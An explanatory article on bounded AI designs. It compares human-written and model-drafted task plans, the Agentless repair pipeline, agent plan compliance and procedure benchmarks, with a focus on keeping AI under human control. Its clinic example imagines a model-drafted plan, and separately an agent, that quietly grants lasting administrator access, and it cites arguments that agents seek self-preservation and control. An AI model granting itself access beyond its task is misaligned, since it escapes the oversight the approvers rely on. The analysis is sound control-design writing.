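# Human-authored and model-proposed task decompositions in bounded AI designs

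## What a bounded AI design is, and where its plan comes from

A bounded AI design uses a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) for long tasks without letting the model direct them. Engineers split the task into short model calls. Each call receives a fixed input, returns output in a fixed format, has only the permissions its step needs, and then ends. The model carries no goal from one call to the next. Ordinary software passes results between calls, and a plan determines which call comes next.

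The usual alternative is an autonomous agent, a model that chooses and carries out its own next steps until it has finished the task. Such agents can be simple to build. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, describes the typical agent as an LLM using tools in a loop, where the result of each action informs the choice of the next. Anthropic reserves "workflow" for systems in which predefined code connects the model calls, and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. A later Anthropic guide, *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), says that a fully autonomous agent decides which tools to use, in what order to do things, and when to stop. A workflow in Anthropic's sense can still be looser than a bounded design, because a step may contain a small agent as long as the overall path stays fixed.

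In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that even very advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, with no single agent pursuing aims of its own. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a short reference entry on an online forum, defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's example is translation, where the task ends once the system has turned one text into another. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history or chemistry, but that knowledge would give it no reason to pursue a strategy in the world. The bounds therefore apply to the task and don't limit how capable the model used in each call can be.

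### What a plan contains

Suppose a clinic wants to move its appointment records to a new database. The job has six steps:

1. Export the records from the old system.
2. Match the old fields to the new ones.
3. Remove duplicates.
4. Load the records into the new database.
5. Check the counts.
6. Retire the old system.

A model can help with most of this. In the second step, for instance, a single call could take two lists of column names and return a table matching the old columns to the new ones. But the call has access only to those lists. Its input does not show whether the export worked, and it has no part in what happens after it returns the table. The job therefore needs a plan outside the calls, which researchers also call a task decomposition. The plan divides a long task into separate model calls by listing the steps, their order and their dependencies.

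Dependencies matter as much as the steps themselves. Loading needs the table of matched fields and the cleaned records, so it has to wait for both. Matching fields needs only the column names, so it could run during the export. Anthropic recommends running steps in sequence when one needs another's output, and in parallel when they are independent and speed matters.

A usable plan also contains checks. In the pattern Anthropic calls prompt chaining, each call works on the previous call's output, and the developer can put a "gate" between calls, which is ordinary code that confirms the work is still on track. The clinic's fifth step is a gate. If the old database held 40,000 appointments and the third step removed 300 duplicates, the new database should hold 39,700, and the old system stays on until the count matches.

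Each step also needs different permissions. The export step needs to read the old database but should not be able to write to it. The loading step needs to write to the new one, and only the last step needs permission to shut anything down. In a well-made plan, each permission expires when its step ends, which is a large part of what makes the design bounded in practice.

People split up work in this way for reasons that have little to do with safety. Anthropic presents prompt chaining as a way to trade speed for accuracy by making each call easier. It matters for safety because it also puts the plan outside the model, where a person can read it before anything runs. Drexler's later essay *The Open Agency Model* contrasts this with a single powerful agent, whose plans may be internal and opaque. Separate components can carry out a plan only if they can interpret its steps, and with some caveats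 a person can read those steps too.

### Who writes the plan

The plan in a bounded design can be human-authored, meaning that a person chose its steps, even if a model carries out every one. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this human-only decomposition in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, a survey of methods that use extra computation to get better answers, and consider it well suited to tasks with a known process. Their example is a software-writing system that follows the "waterfall" sequence of design, coding, code completion, review and testing. Database migration also has a known process, and a clinic manager who had been through one could write down the six steps from memory.

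A model can also draft the plan, which a person then approves, edits or rejects. This is called a model-drafted plan. An approver is a person whose role is to accept or refuse what the model proposes. Model-drafted plans are attractive because they are flexible. As Yang and colleagues note, some tasks have no standard structure, and a model can produce a breakdown that fits the particular request.

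This second arrangement has long been part of the AI safety debate, often as a picture of safe AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of a charity that worked on risks from advanced AI, Holden Karnofsky complained that the charity neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to take it or ask for another. In this scheme, both a tool and an agent first calculate the action that would do best on some measure, but the tool then shows the user the result, while the agent carries it out. Because the tool already does the planning, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* called the proposal a kind of "planning Oracle".

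Drexler's proposals divide the work in a similar way. He argued in 2019 that people would feel little pressure to hand strategic decisions to machines, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options and let someone choose. In the open agency model, some AI systems generate a range of plans, others criticise them to help with the selection, and others carry out the chosen plan within a schedule and a budget. Karnofsky and Drexler both relied for safety on what happened between the proposal and the action, so neither needed a person to think up the steps.

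In the third arrangement, a model plans and acts alone. It may write down its plan and may change it partway through, but nobody has to approve the plan.

Real systems mix these. Yang and colleagues describe a popular hybrid in which people fix the outline and the model fills in the detail. The pattern that Anthropic calls orchestrator-workers is harder to classify. A central model breaks down the task as it arrives and delegates the pieces to other model calls. Anthropic lists this pattern among the workflows, although no person chose the subtasks. If someone reviews the list of subtasks before the work starts, it is a model-drafted plan. Without that review, the system is much closer to an autonomous agent than the label "workflow" suggests.

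### Where the arrangements fall on a scale of user roles

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a finer scale. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to run without its user, and distinguish five levels by the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts these levels. The table shows the five levels alongside the three arrangements.

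| Level and user's role | Who plans | What the user can do | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | Direct the whole job and call on the agent for help | A person writes the plan |
| 2. Collaborator | Both; the agent offers a first draft | Change, add or delete steps directly, and take over the work at any time | A model drafts, a person approves |
| 3. Consultant | The agent | Ask for changes, which the agent works into a new draft | A model drafts, a person approves |
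| 4. Approver | The agent | Read the plan, and answer when the agent needs a password, gets stuck or wants consent to a consequential action | Between the second and the third |
| 5. Observer | The agent, which revises the plan as it goes | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch | A model plans and acts alone |

Feng and colleagues call the user at level 4 an approver, but this user does not approve the plan. In their worked example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The level 4 agent displays its plan only for transparency and starts work. Later it asks the user to confirm a report format it has already picked, where a level 3 agent might have asked what the report needed to do. A person who reads a whole draft plan and must agree before anything runs has more control than that, and is closer to level 2 or 3. "Approver"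 in the wider sense of someone who accepts or refuses proposals covers users at all three middle levels, though their power over the steps varies a good deal.

The fit is also loose at the bottom of the scale, because Feng and colleagues measure how involved the user is, not who wrote the plan. They rate an agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day as low on agency (the capacity to form an intention and act on it) and high on autonomy. By the same reasoning, a migration script that follows the manager's own six steps overnight, unsupervised, would count as fairly autonomous even though no model chose anything. The placings in the table therefore describe only the planning stage, not how closely anyone supervises the work afterwards.

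Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. They keep the model, the tools and the request the same across all five levels and change only the user's role. They observe that a level 4 agent that needs only one simple approval from its user to earn money carries similar risks to a level 5 agent that can earn it alone, even though a safety framework might rate the level 4 agent as less dangerous. An approval step reduces risk only if users sometimes refuse, and how often they do is an empirical question.

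### Why the author of the steps might matter

People propose non-agentic designs because they worry about what a capable system with goals might do. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that current training methods can leave an agent with aims nobody intended, and that almost any aim gives a capable agent a reason to preserve itself and gain control over its surroundings. They argue that dangerous agency requires a combination of intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. A designer can therefore keep the intelligence and reduce the other two, which is roughly the purpose of using short calls with narrow permissions and no lasting goal. But Bengio and colleagues also describe planning as reasoning about which sequence of actions will be most successful, and they warn that a user could turn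 even the non-agentic system they propose into an agent, perhaps inadvertently, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and having other software carry out the answers. A model-drafted plan partly resembles this, though less so where the model drafts once and never sees the results, and a person must consent before the plan is carried out. Even then, a model has chosen the sequence of bounded calls, and it is unclear how much of the original safety argument still applies.

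In the clinic example, the difference can look small. Suppose the manager is busy and asks a model for a migration plan. The draft contains the same six steps, sensibly ordered, plus a seventh that gives the migration script permanent administrator access to the new database. The stated reason is that stray records often turn up in the weeks after a migration, and with standing access the script can correct them without anyone arranging a new login. This is plausible, and a tired administrator might well have done the same.

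The seventh step follows the rules for model calls because it is short, has a fixed input and output, and ends. The model that drafted it may have had no aim beyond a smooth migration. But unlike the other permissions in the plan, the one granted in this step doesn't lapse when the step ends. It gives a piece of software lasting control over every appointment in the clinic, for a job that should be over in a day.

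What happens next depends on the manager's role. Had the manager written the plan, it would include the step only if the manager had thought of it and wanted it. A collaborator can delete the step. A consultant can object to it and then read a new draft. At level 4, the outcome depends on a list of actions that need consent, which the clinic drew up before the work began. If the list covers deletions and logins but not permission changes, the agent may grant the access without asking. An observer would find the grant in the log after the script already had access.

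## How a person's plan steers short model calls

When a person writes the plan, that person settles the steps before any model runs. A clinic manager who wrote out the six migration steps would get only those six, with no permanent administrator access, provided that something held the model to the list. In a bounded design, ordinary code does this. The best-known example comes from software repair.

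### A fixed pipeline for repairing software

In 2024, many of the systems that used language models to fix bugs were autonomous agents, which read files, ran commands and decided what to try next. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether all this autonomy was necessary. They thought that agents of the time were easily confused by the number of possible actions, and that one wrong step could spoil every later decision. A run might last 30 or 40 turns, which made it hard to find the turn where things went wrong. Their alternative was a pipeline whose order they wrote themselves. It takes a bug report and the project's code, and works as follows:

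1. **Find the files.** The model sees the report and a tree of file names, without the code, and lists the suspicious files. A text-similarity search suggests others, and the software keeps three.
2. **Find the functions.** The model sees a skeleton of those files, mostly the headings of their classes and functions, and picks the parts worth examining.
3. **Find the lines.** The model reads the full code of those parts and names the places to edit. The software repeats this call to get four sets of locations.
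4. **Write patches.** For each set, the model sees the surrounding code and writes ten small edits, which makes 40 candidate patches.
5. **Write a test.** The model writes 40 versions of a short program meant to reproduce the bug. The software runs them on the unrepaired code, discards those that don't show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest.
6. **Choose a patch.** The software runs the project's existing tests and then the new test, discards the patches that do worse, and submits the one that appears most often among the survivors.

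The model does most of the difficult work here, but it never decides what happens next.

Xia and colleagues tested Agentless with OpenAI's GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 real bug reports from open-source projects. It fixed 96 of the bugs (32%) at an average cost of $0.70. SWE-agent, an autonomous agent using the same model, fixed 55 at an average cost of $2.53. Eight closed-source systems did better than Agentless, the best reaching 43%, but no open-source agent did. On SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems that human developers had checked, Agentless solved 38.8% and SWE-agent with GPT-4o solved 23.2%.

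Each step leaves a separate output, which shows where the pipeline goes wrong. In 82% of cases, the files chosen in the first step contained the places that the project's own developers had edited. The figure fell to 58% after the second step and to about half after the third, though a patch in a different place can still work. The checks at the end helped the pipeline choose among the candidate patches. Picking the most common patch without running any tests would have fixed 77 bugs. Adding the existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the newly written test raised it to 96. A perfect choice among the candidates would have fixed 126.

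Compared with the leading commercial agents, the pipeline did worst on reports that gave no clue about where the bug was. An agent can keep searching the code in such cases. *PatchPilot* (2025), which sorts repair systems into "human-based" and "agent-based" planning, identifies another limit, which is that Agentless can't go back and revise its diagnosis if no patch passes the final checks. The designers of Agentless wrote its plan before they had seen the bug and included no step for starting again.

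### Revising a plan by hand

Writing a good plan can take several attempts. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for writing plans at Ought, the organisation that developed the research assistant Elicit. A developer starts with the simplest plan that might work and runs it on examples with known answers. The developer then reads the record of each call to find the step that failed, changes that step, and runs the plan again.

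One of their tasks was to read a report of a clinical trial and work out whether the trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. In the first plan, the model selected the most relevant paragraph and then answered from it. Its answers were right 71% of the time on whether there was a placebo and 25% of the time on what it was. The records showed that in all 14 wrong answers to the yes-or-no question, the first step had missed the passage that most clearly stated there was a placebo.

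The developers therefore wrote a longer plan with two branches, both based on how they read such papers. In one, the model identified each group of patients in the trial and judged whether any of them had received a placebo. In the other, the model considered each paragraph separately and the program combined the answers. Accuracy rose to 98% on the yes-or-no question and, after a similar change to how the program gathered evidence, to 65% on the description. Both tests were small, with 48 examples for the first question and 20 for the second. In two other case studies, accuracy rose from 53% to 70% on how well patients had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers.

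The records also showed that almost all of the improvement on the yes-or-no question came from the paragraph-by-paragraph branch. The branch about groups of patients added very little, although it too followed the developers' own way of reading. A simple keyword search with no language model scored 94% on the same question but only 10% on the description. People who know how they would do a task may still write steps that don't help a model. Ought's developers could find this out because they had the right answers to check against, which a clinic manager planning a single migration would not have.

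Hand-written plans have compensating strengths. In their survey of decomposition methods, Yang and colleagues point out that a designer can counter models' known weaknesses by adding steps, such as a second check of an answer or a step that removes misleading detail. They also note that a fixed structure spares the model from planning, which reduces variation between runs. But Reppert and colleagues expected models eventually to take over creating the decompositions and diagnosing the errors. They hoped that people would still be able to understand, in principle, how a task had been solved.

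### A simple model of success

A planned workflow can fail because the plan was wrong or because a model carried out one of its steps badly. A simple formula separates the two:

S = a × pⁿ

Here S is the chance that the whole task succeeds, a is the chance that the plan is adequate, p is the chance that any given step succeeds, and n is the number of steps. A plan is adequate if the task will succeed when every step goes right.

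If a plan has ten steps, each with a 98% chance of success, the chance that all ten go right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. If the plan has a 70% chance of being adequate, overall success is 0.7 × 0.82, or about 0.57. If it has a 90% chance, overall success is about 0.74. Better execution can't close this gap. With the weaker plan, halving the error rate at each step raises overall success only to about 0.63, and eliminating errors raises it only to 0.70.

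The quality of the plan also limits how long a task can be. Suppose each step again has a 98% chance of success, and someone wants at least an even chance that the whole task succeeds. A plan with a 90% chance of being adequate can run to 29 steps, but one with a 70% chance can run to only 16.

The formula depends on strong assumptions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the pⁿ part and states two of them: every step has the same, independent chance of success, and nothing repairs a mistake once it happens. Including the term *a* adds a third assumption, that an inadequate plan never succeeds. Agentless breaks the second assumption by writing many patches and testing them, which in effect raises p for that stage. Its search for the right lines also succeeds far less than 98% of the time.

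Sinha and colleagues then tested whether the success rate per step stays constant. They gave models the whole plan, so that only execution could fail. In each turn, the model had to look up a word in a table and add its value to a running total. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they answered without reasoning first, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns, even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B. This was partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the context. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not. One of these, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

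A bounded design should weaken this effect, because each call starts without the transcript of earlier ones. Later steps still depend on earlier ones, since a wrong total passed to the next call remains wrong. But if better models push p close to 1, the formula reduces to S ≈ a, and success depends mostly on the plan, so it matters a great deal whether people or models write better plans.

### Fixed pipelines since 2024

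Agentless was soon widely used, and OpenAI adopted it to show how well GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, could program. The advantage over agents didn't last. In OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, published in 2025, o3-mini scored 39% on SWE-bench Verified with Agentless and 61% with internal tools that let it edit and debug repeatedly. OpenAI used slightly different versions of the model for the two scores, but this probably doesn't explain the 22-point gap.

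The results were less clear for other models. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, list Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 50.8% in an Agentless-style pipeline and 49.0% as an agent. The scores are close, but the pipeline had an advantage because it could choose from 40 patches and 40 tests on each problem, while the agent had one attempt. They also trained their own model for the pipeline and reached 60.4%, the best result for a fixed workflow at the time, though by then Claude 4 Sonnet was scoring 72.7% as an agent. They mainly argued that practice in a fixed pipeline teaches a model skills it can later use as an agent, so they treated the pipeline as a stage of training rather than the final product.

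Pipelines of this kind are still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training a general reasoning model, uses a simplified Agentless for its software tasks. But the usual way to test a model has changed. In *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark, the standard setup is a simple loop in which the model takes one action after another.

A fixed pipeline also depends on the information that reaches its steps. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) tested five repair systems, including Agentless and SWE-agent, with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite. Each system ran once with the original bug reports and once with an automatic diagnosis of the failure added to each. Across the five systems, the diagnosis raised the share of bugs fixed from 48.5% to 70.9%, and every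 system improved significantly.

Each phase of Agentless starts from the bug report, so the diagnosis reached every phase while the plan stayed the same. Some of the pipeline's failures therefore came from missing information rather than the order of its steps. Smytzek and colleagues derived the diagnoses from the benchmark's tests, and a developer facing a new bug might not have such tests.

### When the plan is only advice

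Developers often combine the two approaches by writing a plan and putting it in an autonomous agent's instructions, where no code enforces it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied how closely agents follow such plans. They analysed 21,120 trajectories (records of everything an agent did on a task) from SWE-agent, running with one of four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Their main tests used 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified.

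SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases. The agent navigates to the relevant code, reproduces the bug with a new test, patches the code, and validates the patch. To measure plan compliance, the degree to which the steps carried out match the plan, Liu and colleagues combine three scores:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

- **PPC, phase compliance,** is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the trajectory at all.
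- **POC, order compliance,** is the share of the plan's phases that first appear in the right relative order.
- **PPF, phase fidelity,** falls when the agent adds phases of its own. It is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the trajectory together.

In two of their examples, the agent fails to fix the bug. In the first, it tries to reproduce the bug before looking around the code, then navigates, patches and validates. All four phases appear, so PPC is 1. Three of the four are in the right order, so POC is 0.75. There are no extra phases, so PPF is 1, and the overall score is the cube root of 0.75, about 0.91. In the second, the agent navigates, patches and submits without testing. PPC and POC are both 0.5, which gives an overall score of about 0.63.

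A high score therefore doesn't mean that the work was good. It also doesn't mean that the agent stayed within safe limits, because the formula treats all extra phases alike. If an agent carried out the clinic's six steps in order and then granted itself permanent administrator access, PPC and POC would be 1 and PPF would be 6/7, for an overall score of 0.95. The agent that merely started with the wrong phase scored lower than that.

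Liu and colleagues ran each model under eight plan settings:

| Setting | Effect on the number of problems solved |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | The baseline for the other settings |
| No plan | Lower for all four models, most of all DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduction left out | Lower for all four models |
| Validation left out | Much lower for GPT-5 mini, slightly lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Lower for DeepSeek-V3; small drops for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, probably due to chance |
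| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change, except a large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduction moved after patching | Moderately lower for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small; almost no change for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Higher for all four models |

The standard plan helped even the DeepSeek models, which often skipped or reordered its phases. Closer compliance was significantly linked to solving the problem for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy problems, where that step may have been unnecessary.

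Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase. Leaving out the phase seems to have worked as an instruction to skip it, and both models solved fewer problems as a result. DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret. In 349 of its runs without the reproduction phase, it wrote its commands in the wrong format, which often ended the run. The same thing happened in 413 runs when the only change was a request for a summary, so the large drops for this model don't show much about the plans themselves.

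Sensible additions to a plan could also do harm when they clashed with what a model normally did. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran a project's existing tests unprompted, so adding this step changed little. DeepSeek-V3 did not, and when the plan had it run them, the long test output seems to have shifted its attention from the bug to problems with the test environment. When the plan told agents to reproduce the bug after patching it, Devstral-small often kept to its usual order. Liu and colleagues see this as agents preferring a workflow that works better. That may be right for bug fixing, but it also means the agent did not follow the order a person had specified.

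Even a good plan sometimes hurt performance. After Liu and colleagues excluded problems with inconsistent results, each model had between 4 and 16 problems that it solved only without a plan. In these cases, the standard plan called for a reproduction test, and the model wrote a faulty one and then spent the run trying to pass it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues warn that the models may have seen some of these solutions in training.

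Other evidence suggests that instructions of this kind can have small effects. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of how coding agents are built, cites an experiment in which prompts that added or removed testing changed success by at most 2.6 percentage points. The four models in *From Plan to Action* are older or smaller than the best models of late 2026, which may follow written plans more closely. However, models may follow plans less closely on harder work. Average compliance was 13% lower on 31 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark.

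### What a person controls by writing the plan

Writing the plan gives a person control only to the extent that the model follows it. In the clinic, the manager could write "do not grant lasting access" in an agent's instructions, but this works only if the model complies. The manager could instead run the agent under an account that cannot grant lasting access, which works whether or not the model complies.

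Some developers accept a less flexible system for this reason. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) describes a search for software bugs that follows a fixed workflow, as Agentless does. Two runs on the same code go through the same steps and differ only in what the individual model calls return. Other developers enforce part of the plan. In *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a system for software repair, code enforces some of the rules. Other rules are only instructions in the prompt, and the developers check the agent's records afterwards to see whether it followed them.

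Code can guarantee that a step runs, but not that the model does it properly. For example, before Agentless compares its patches, it asks a model which existing tests to ignore because a correct fix might change the behaviour they check. A careless answer could remove a test that would have caught a bad patch, even though every step ran in the prescribed order. Checking whether a step used the prescribed method takes a separate audit.

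When the order of steps is enforced, someone also has to keep the plan up to date. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a research agent for recommender systems that at first followed a sequence engineers had written for reading, checking and repair. New research papers and business needs often required another branch in the code, so the team let the agent decide what to read and what to revise. Code still controls the agent's permissions, budget, output checks and delivery of the result.

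## Do model-drafted plans perform better than human ones?

Engineers who don't want to write and maintain a plan themselves could have a model draft it, while code still makes the calls to the model. But if model drafts worked much better than human plans, anyone using a bounded design for safety would have to either keep writing the steps and accept worse results, or let a model write them to keep up with autonomous agents.

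### How a model drafts a plan

The simplest way to get a plan from a model is to describe the task and ask for one. Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for plans this way. Their prompt described the task, listed the four actions available to the model that would carry out the plan, and showed two sample steps. Each step needed a name, the result it should achieve, the files that would confirm the result, and any substeps. For the clinic's migration, the manager would describe the two databases, list the available tools, and give a sample step such as "Export the records. Result: the export file contains every appointment."

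*Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could turn a request into a working diagram of steps for Dify, a platform that companies use to build workflows. The model received descriptions of 20 kinds of step, such as running code or branching on a condition, and returned a list of steps and the connections between them. Zhong and colleagues loaded each workflow into Dify and ran it on test cases. The best of 15 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, drafted a valid workflow 80% of the time, and its workflows met the requirements in 60% of the test cases. Some drafts had steps that relied on the output of later steps, or steps connected to nothing. Most models also did worse as the user changed the requirements over several rounds. Automatic error repair added at most 6 percentage points.

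Other systems, including the early research systems ADAS and AFlow (both 2024), generate many candidate plans and search for a good one. In ADAS, a model wrote new agent designs as code, tested them, and drew on an archive of earlier designs to write the next. AFlow used a tree search over workflows, also written as code, and put more effort into variations on those that had scored well. Both needed a set of tasks with a way to score the answers, which the clinic doesn't have for its one-time migration.

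A model can also revise a draft by reading the record of a failed run, working out which instruction caused the failure, and changing it. Ought's developers did the same by hand when they improved their plan for reading clinical trials.

### Measuring parity

A bounded design reaches parity when its workflow succeeds as often as an autonomous agent on the same tasks with the same model. A simple ratio shows how close it comes:

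R = (D − B) / (A − B)

Here B is the success rate of a single model call, D that of the decomposed workflow, and A that of the autonomous agent. If R is 0, the workflow does no better than a single call. If R is 1, the workflow matches the agent, and if R is above 1, the workflow does better than the agent.

Suppose a single call solves 20% of a set of tasks and an agent solves 60%. A human-authored plan that solves 50% has an R of 0.75, and a model-drafted plan that solves 56% has an R of 0.90. Parity depends on model drafting to the extent that R is higher with the model's plan. Using H for human and M for model, the difference is

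R_M − R_H = (D_M − D_H) / (A − B)

which comes to 0.15 in this example. The ratio is useful only when the agent does clearly better than a single call. If the agent solved just 22% of the tasks, the same six-point difference between the plans would become a difference of 3 in R.

The SWE-bench Verified results for Agentless put limits on R even without a figure for B. With GPT-4o, Agentless scored 38.8% and SWE-agent scored 23.2%, so R is at least 1.67, provided that a single call did worse than SWE-agent. With o3-mini, Agentless scored 39% and OpenAI's own agent scored 61%, so R is at most 0.64. The human plan's success rate was almost the same in both comparisons, but R fell from well above 1 to well below it. The comparisons used different agents as well as different models, so this fall doesn't measure progress in models alone.

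For a designer who wants people to choose the steps, R_H matters more than the difference between the two ratios. If human plans reach parity, the designer can keep them and still match an agent, even if model drafts would do better. But if only model drafts reach parity, a design that keeps people in charge of the steps performs worse than an agent.

### Hand-written and model-written task networks

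Hsiao and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using their own system, ProcLLM. It relies on task networks, an old planning technique that breaks each task into smaller steps until every step is simple enough to carry out. The model works on one step at a time. It receives its notes, its recent commands and the result of its last action, and it can read a file, overwrite one, add to one, or request a check. A separate model call then uses the relevant files to check whether the step has achieved its result. If it has, ordinary code moves on to the next step. The model can't change the order of the steps, but it chooses its own actions within each one, so ProcLLM is looser than a bounded design.

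The researchers compared a network they had written themselves, a network from Gemini, and no network. Without a network, the model received the whole task as one step and worked as an autonomous agent, with up to 100 turns, as in the other conditions.

The hand-written networks greatly improved results on a simplified version of Travel Planner, a benchmark in which models book trips by searching databases. Each of the 43 trips needed an outbound flight, a return flight and a hotel. With the network, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b got the first flight right on 81% of trips, both flights on 60%, and the whole booking on 40%. Without it, the model never got the first flight right. Nvidia's Nemotron 70b completed 12% of the bookings with the network and none without it.

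Hsiao and colleagues compared Gemini's networks with the hand-written ones on two other tasks. One was Blocks World, a classic planning puzzle in which the model rearranges stacks of blocks. As the puzzles grew from three blocks to nine, gpt-oss-120b still solved 70% with the hand-written network, compared with less than 5% with no network. Gemini's network also raised the success rate a great deal, sometimes more than the hand-written one and sometimes less. Hsiao and colleagues concluded that model-written networks help but tend to be less specific.

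In the other task, Unit Movement, a model moves groups of soldiers across a map to surround a target from three sides. In the hand-written network, the model had to sort the soldiers into three groups, choose a strategy for each, and then work out the moves one group at a time. In Gemini's network, it had to read the request, read the rules, write notes, plan a strategy, and write down the actions. Those steps would suit almost any task, although Gemini's task description included advice to divide the soldiers into groups.

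The agent in this experiment was a weak baseline. Without a network, gpt-oss-120b often read the request, then the rules, then the request again, and ran out of turns without taking notes. Hsiao and colleagues found that mentioning notes in the goal reduced this problem in Blocks World. Some of the networks' benefit therefore came from a reminder to take notes, and a better agent would have narrowed the gap.

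The comparison between the human and the model is also uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably stronger than the models that carried out its networks, and it had two valid sample steps to work from. A model drafting a plan for itself might do worse. Gemini also wrote only one network for each task, so the results don't show how much its drafts vary.

### Written procedures

Most of the other evidence concerns what developers call "skills", which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material, that an agent can consult. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of skills, distinguishes them from plans. A plan breaks down one task and usually lasts for one session, while a skill persists and applies to a class of tasks. An agent is also usually free to ignore a skill, unlike a plan in a bounded design. Experiments with skills can therefore show whether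 people or models write better instructions, but they reveal less about workflows made of short calls.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity. Procedures that contributors had selected for the tasks raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

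For three combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agents write their own procedures. One agent studied a task and wrote instructions without solving it, and a fresh agent then attempted the task with only those instructions. In an early version of the benchmark, which Jiang and colleagues cite, self-written procedures lowered success by 1.3 points. In the current version, they lower it by much more:

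| Agent and model | No procedure | Self-written | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The tasks and models changed between versions, so this doesn't show that newer models write worse instructions. Li and colleagues examined a few runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened or mentioned the procedure. In a run with Claude Code, the first agent produced a correct answer while studying the task, but stored it in a temporary folder because its instructions said not to solve the task. The run ended while that agent was still writing the procedure. These failures came from the handover between agents and had little to do with the quality of the instructions.

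Other procedures contained mistakes. For a task about a 3D scan, the model wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The second agent ran the script without questioning it, and its answer was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated procedure warned against this assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres too, which makes the case less damning. The clearest success for a self-written procedure is no more encouraging, because the model had written it inside the test environment and listed the specific faults to fix, which made it closer to an answer key than a procedure.

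*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) reported a result more favourable to models. Its benchmark, AFTER, contains 382 workplace tasks from six roles in technology companies. In the main comparison, 13 models attempted each task in a single call without tools. They were given a handcrafted procedure, a model-generated one, or none. A task counted as solved only if the answer passed every test.

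The generated procedures did better overall for 12 of the 13 models, the exception being gpt-oss-20b. The table shows the share of tasks solved in each role, averaged over all 13 models:

| Role | No procedure | Handcrafted | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | 49.4% | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| Data scientist | 32.9% | 33.2% | 38.0% |
| Generative AI engineer | 32.3% | 33.3% | 35.7% |
| Infrastructure engineer | 39.0% | 35.7% | 40.4% |
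| Project manager | 16.9% | 20.6% | 21.6% |
| Software engineer | 26.9% | 25.5% | 26.0% |

Across all the tasks, the models averaged 34.1% with no procedure, 34.1% with a handcrafted one and 36.8% with a generated one. The generated procedures did better than the handcrafted ones, but the handcrafted ones gave no benefit on average and lowered scores on infrastructure tasks. On software engineering tasks, the models scored highest with no procedure. Even for a single model, the better type of procedure depended on the task. GPT-5.4, the strongest in the group, solved 55% of the data science tasks with generated procedures and 47% with handcrafted ones, but on project management it scored 33.8% with generated procedures and 44.6% with handcrafted ones.

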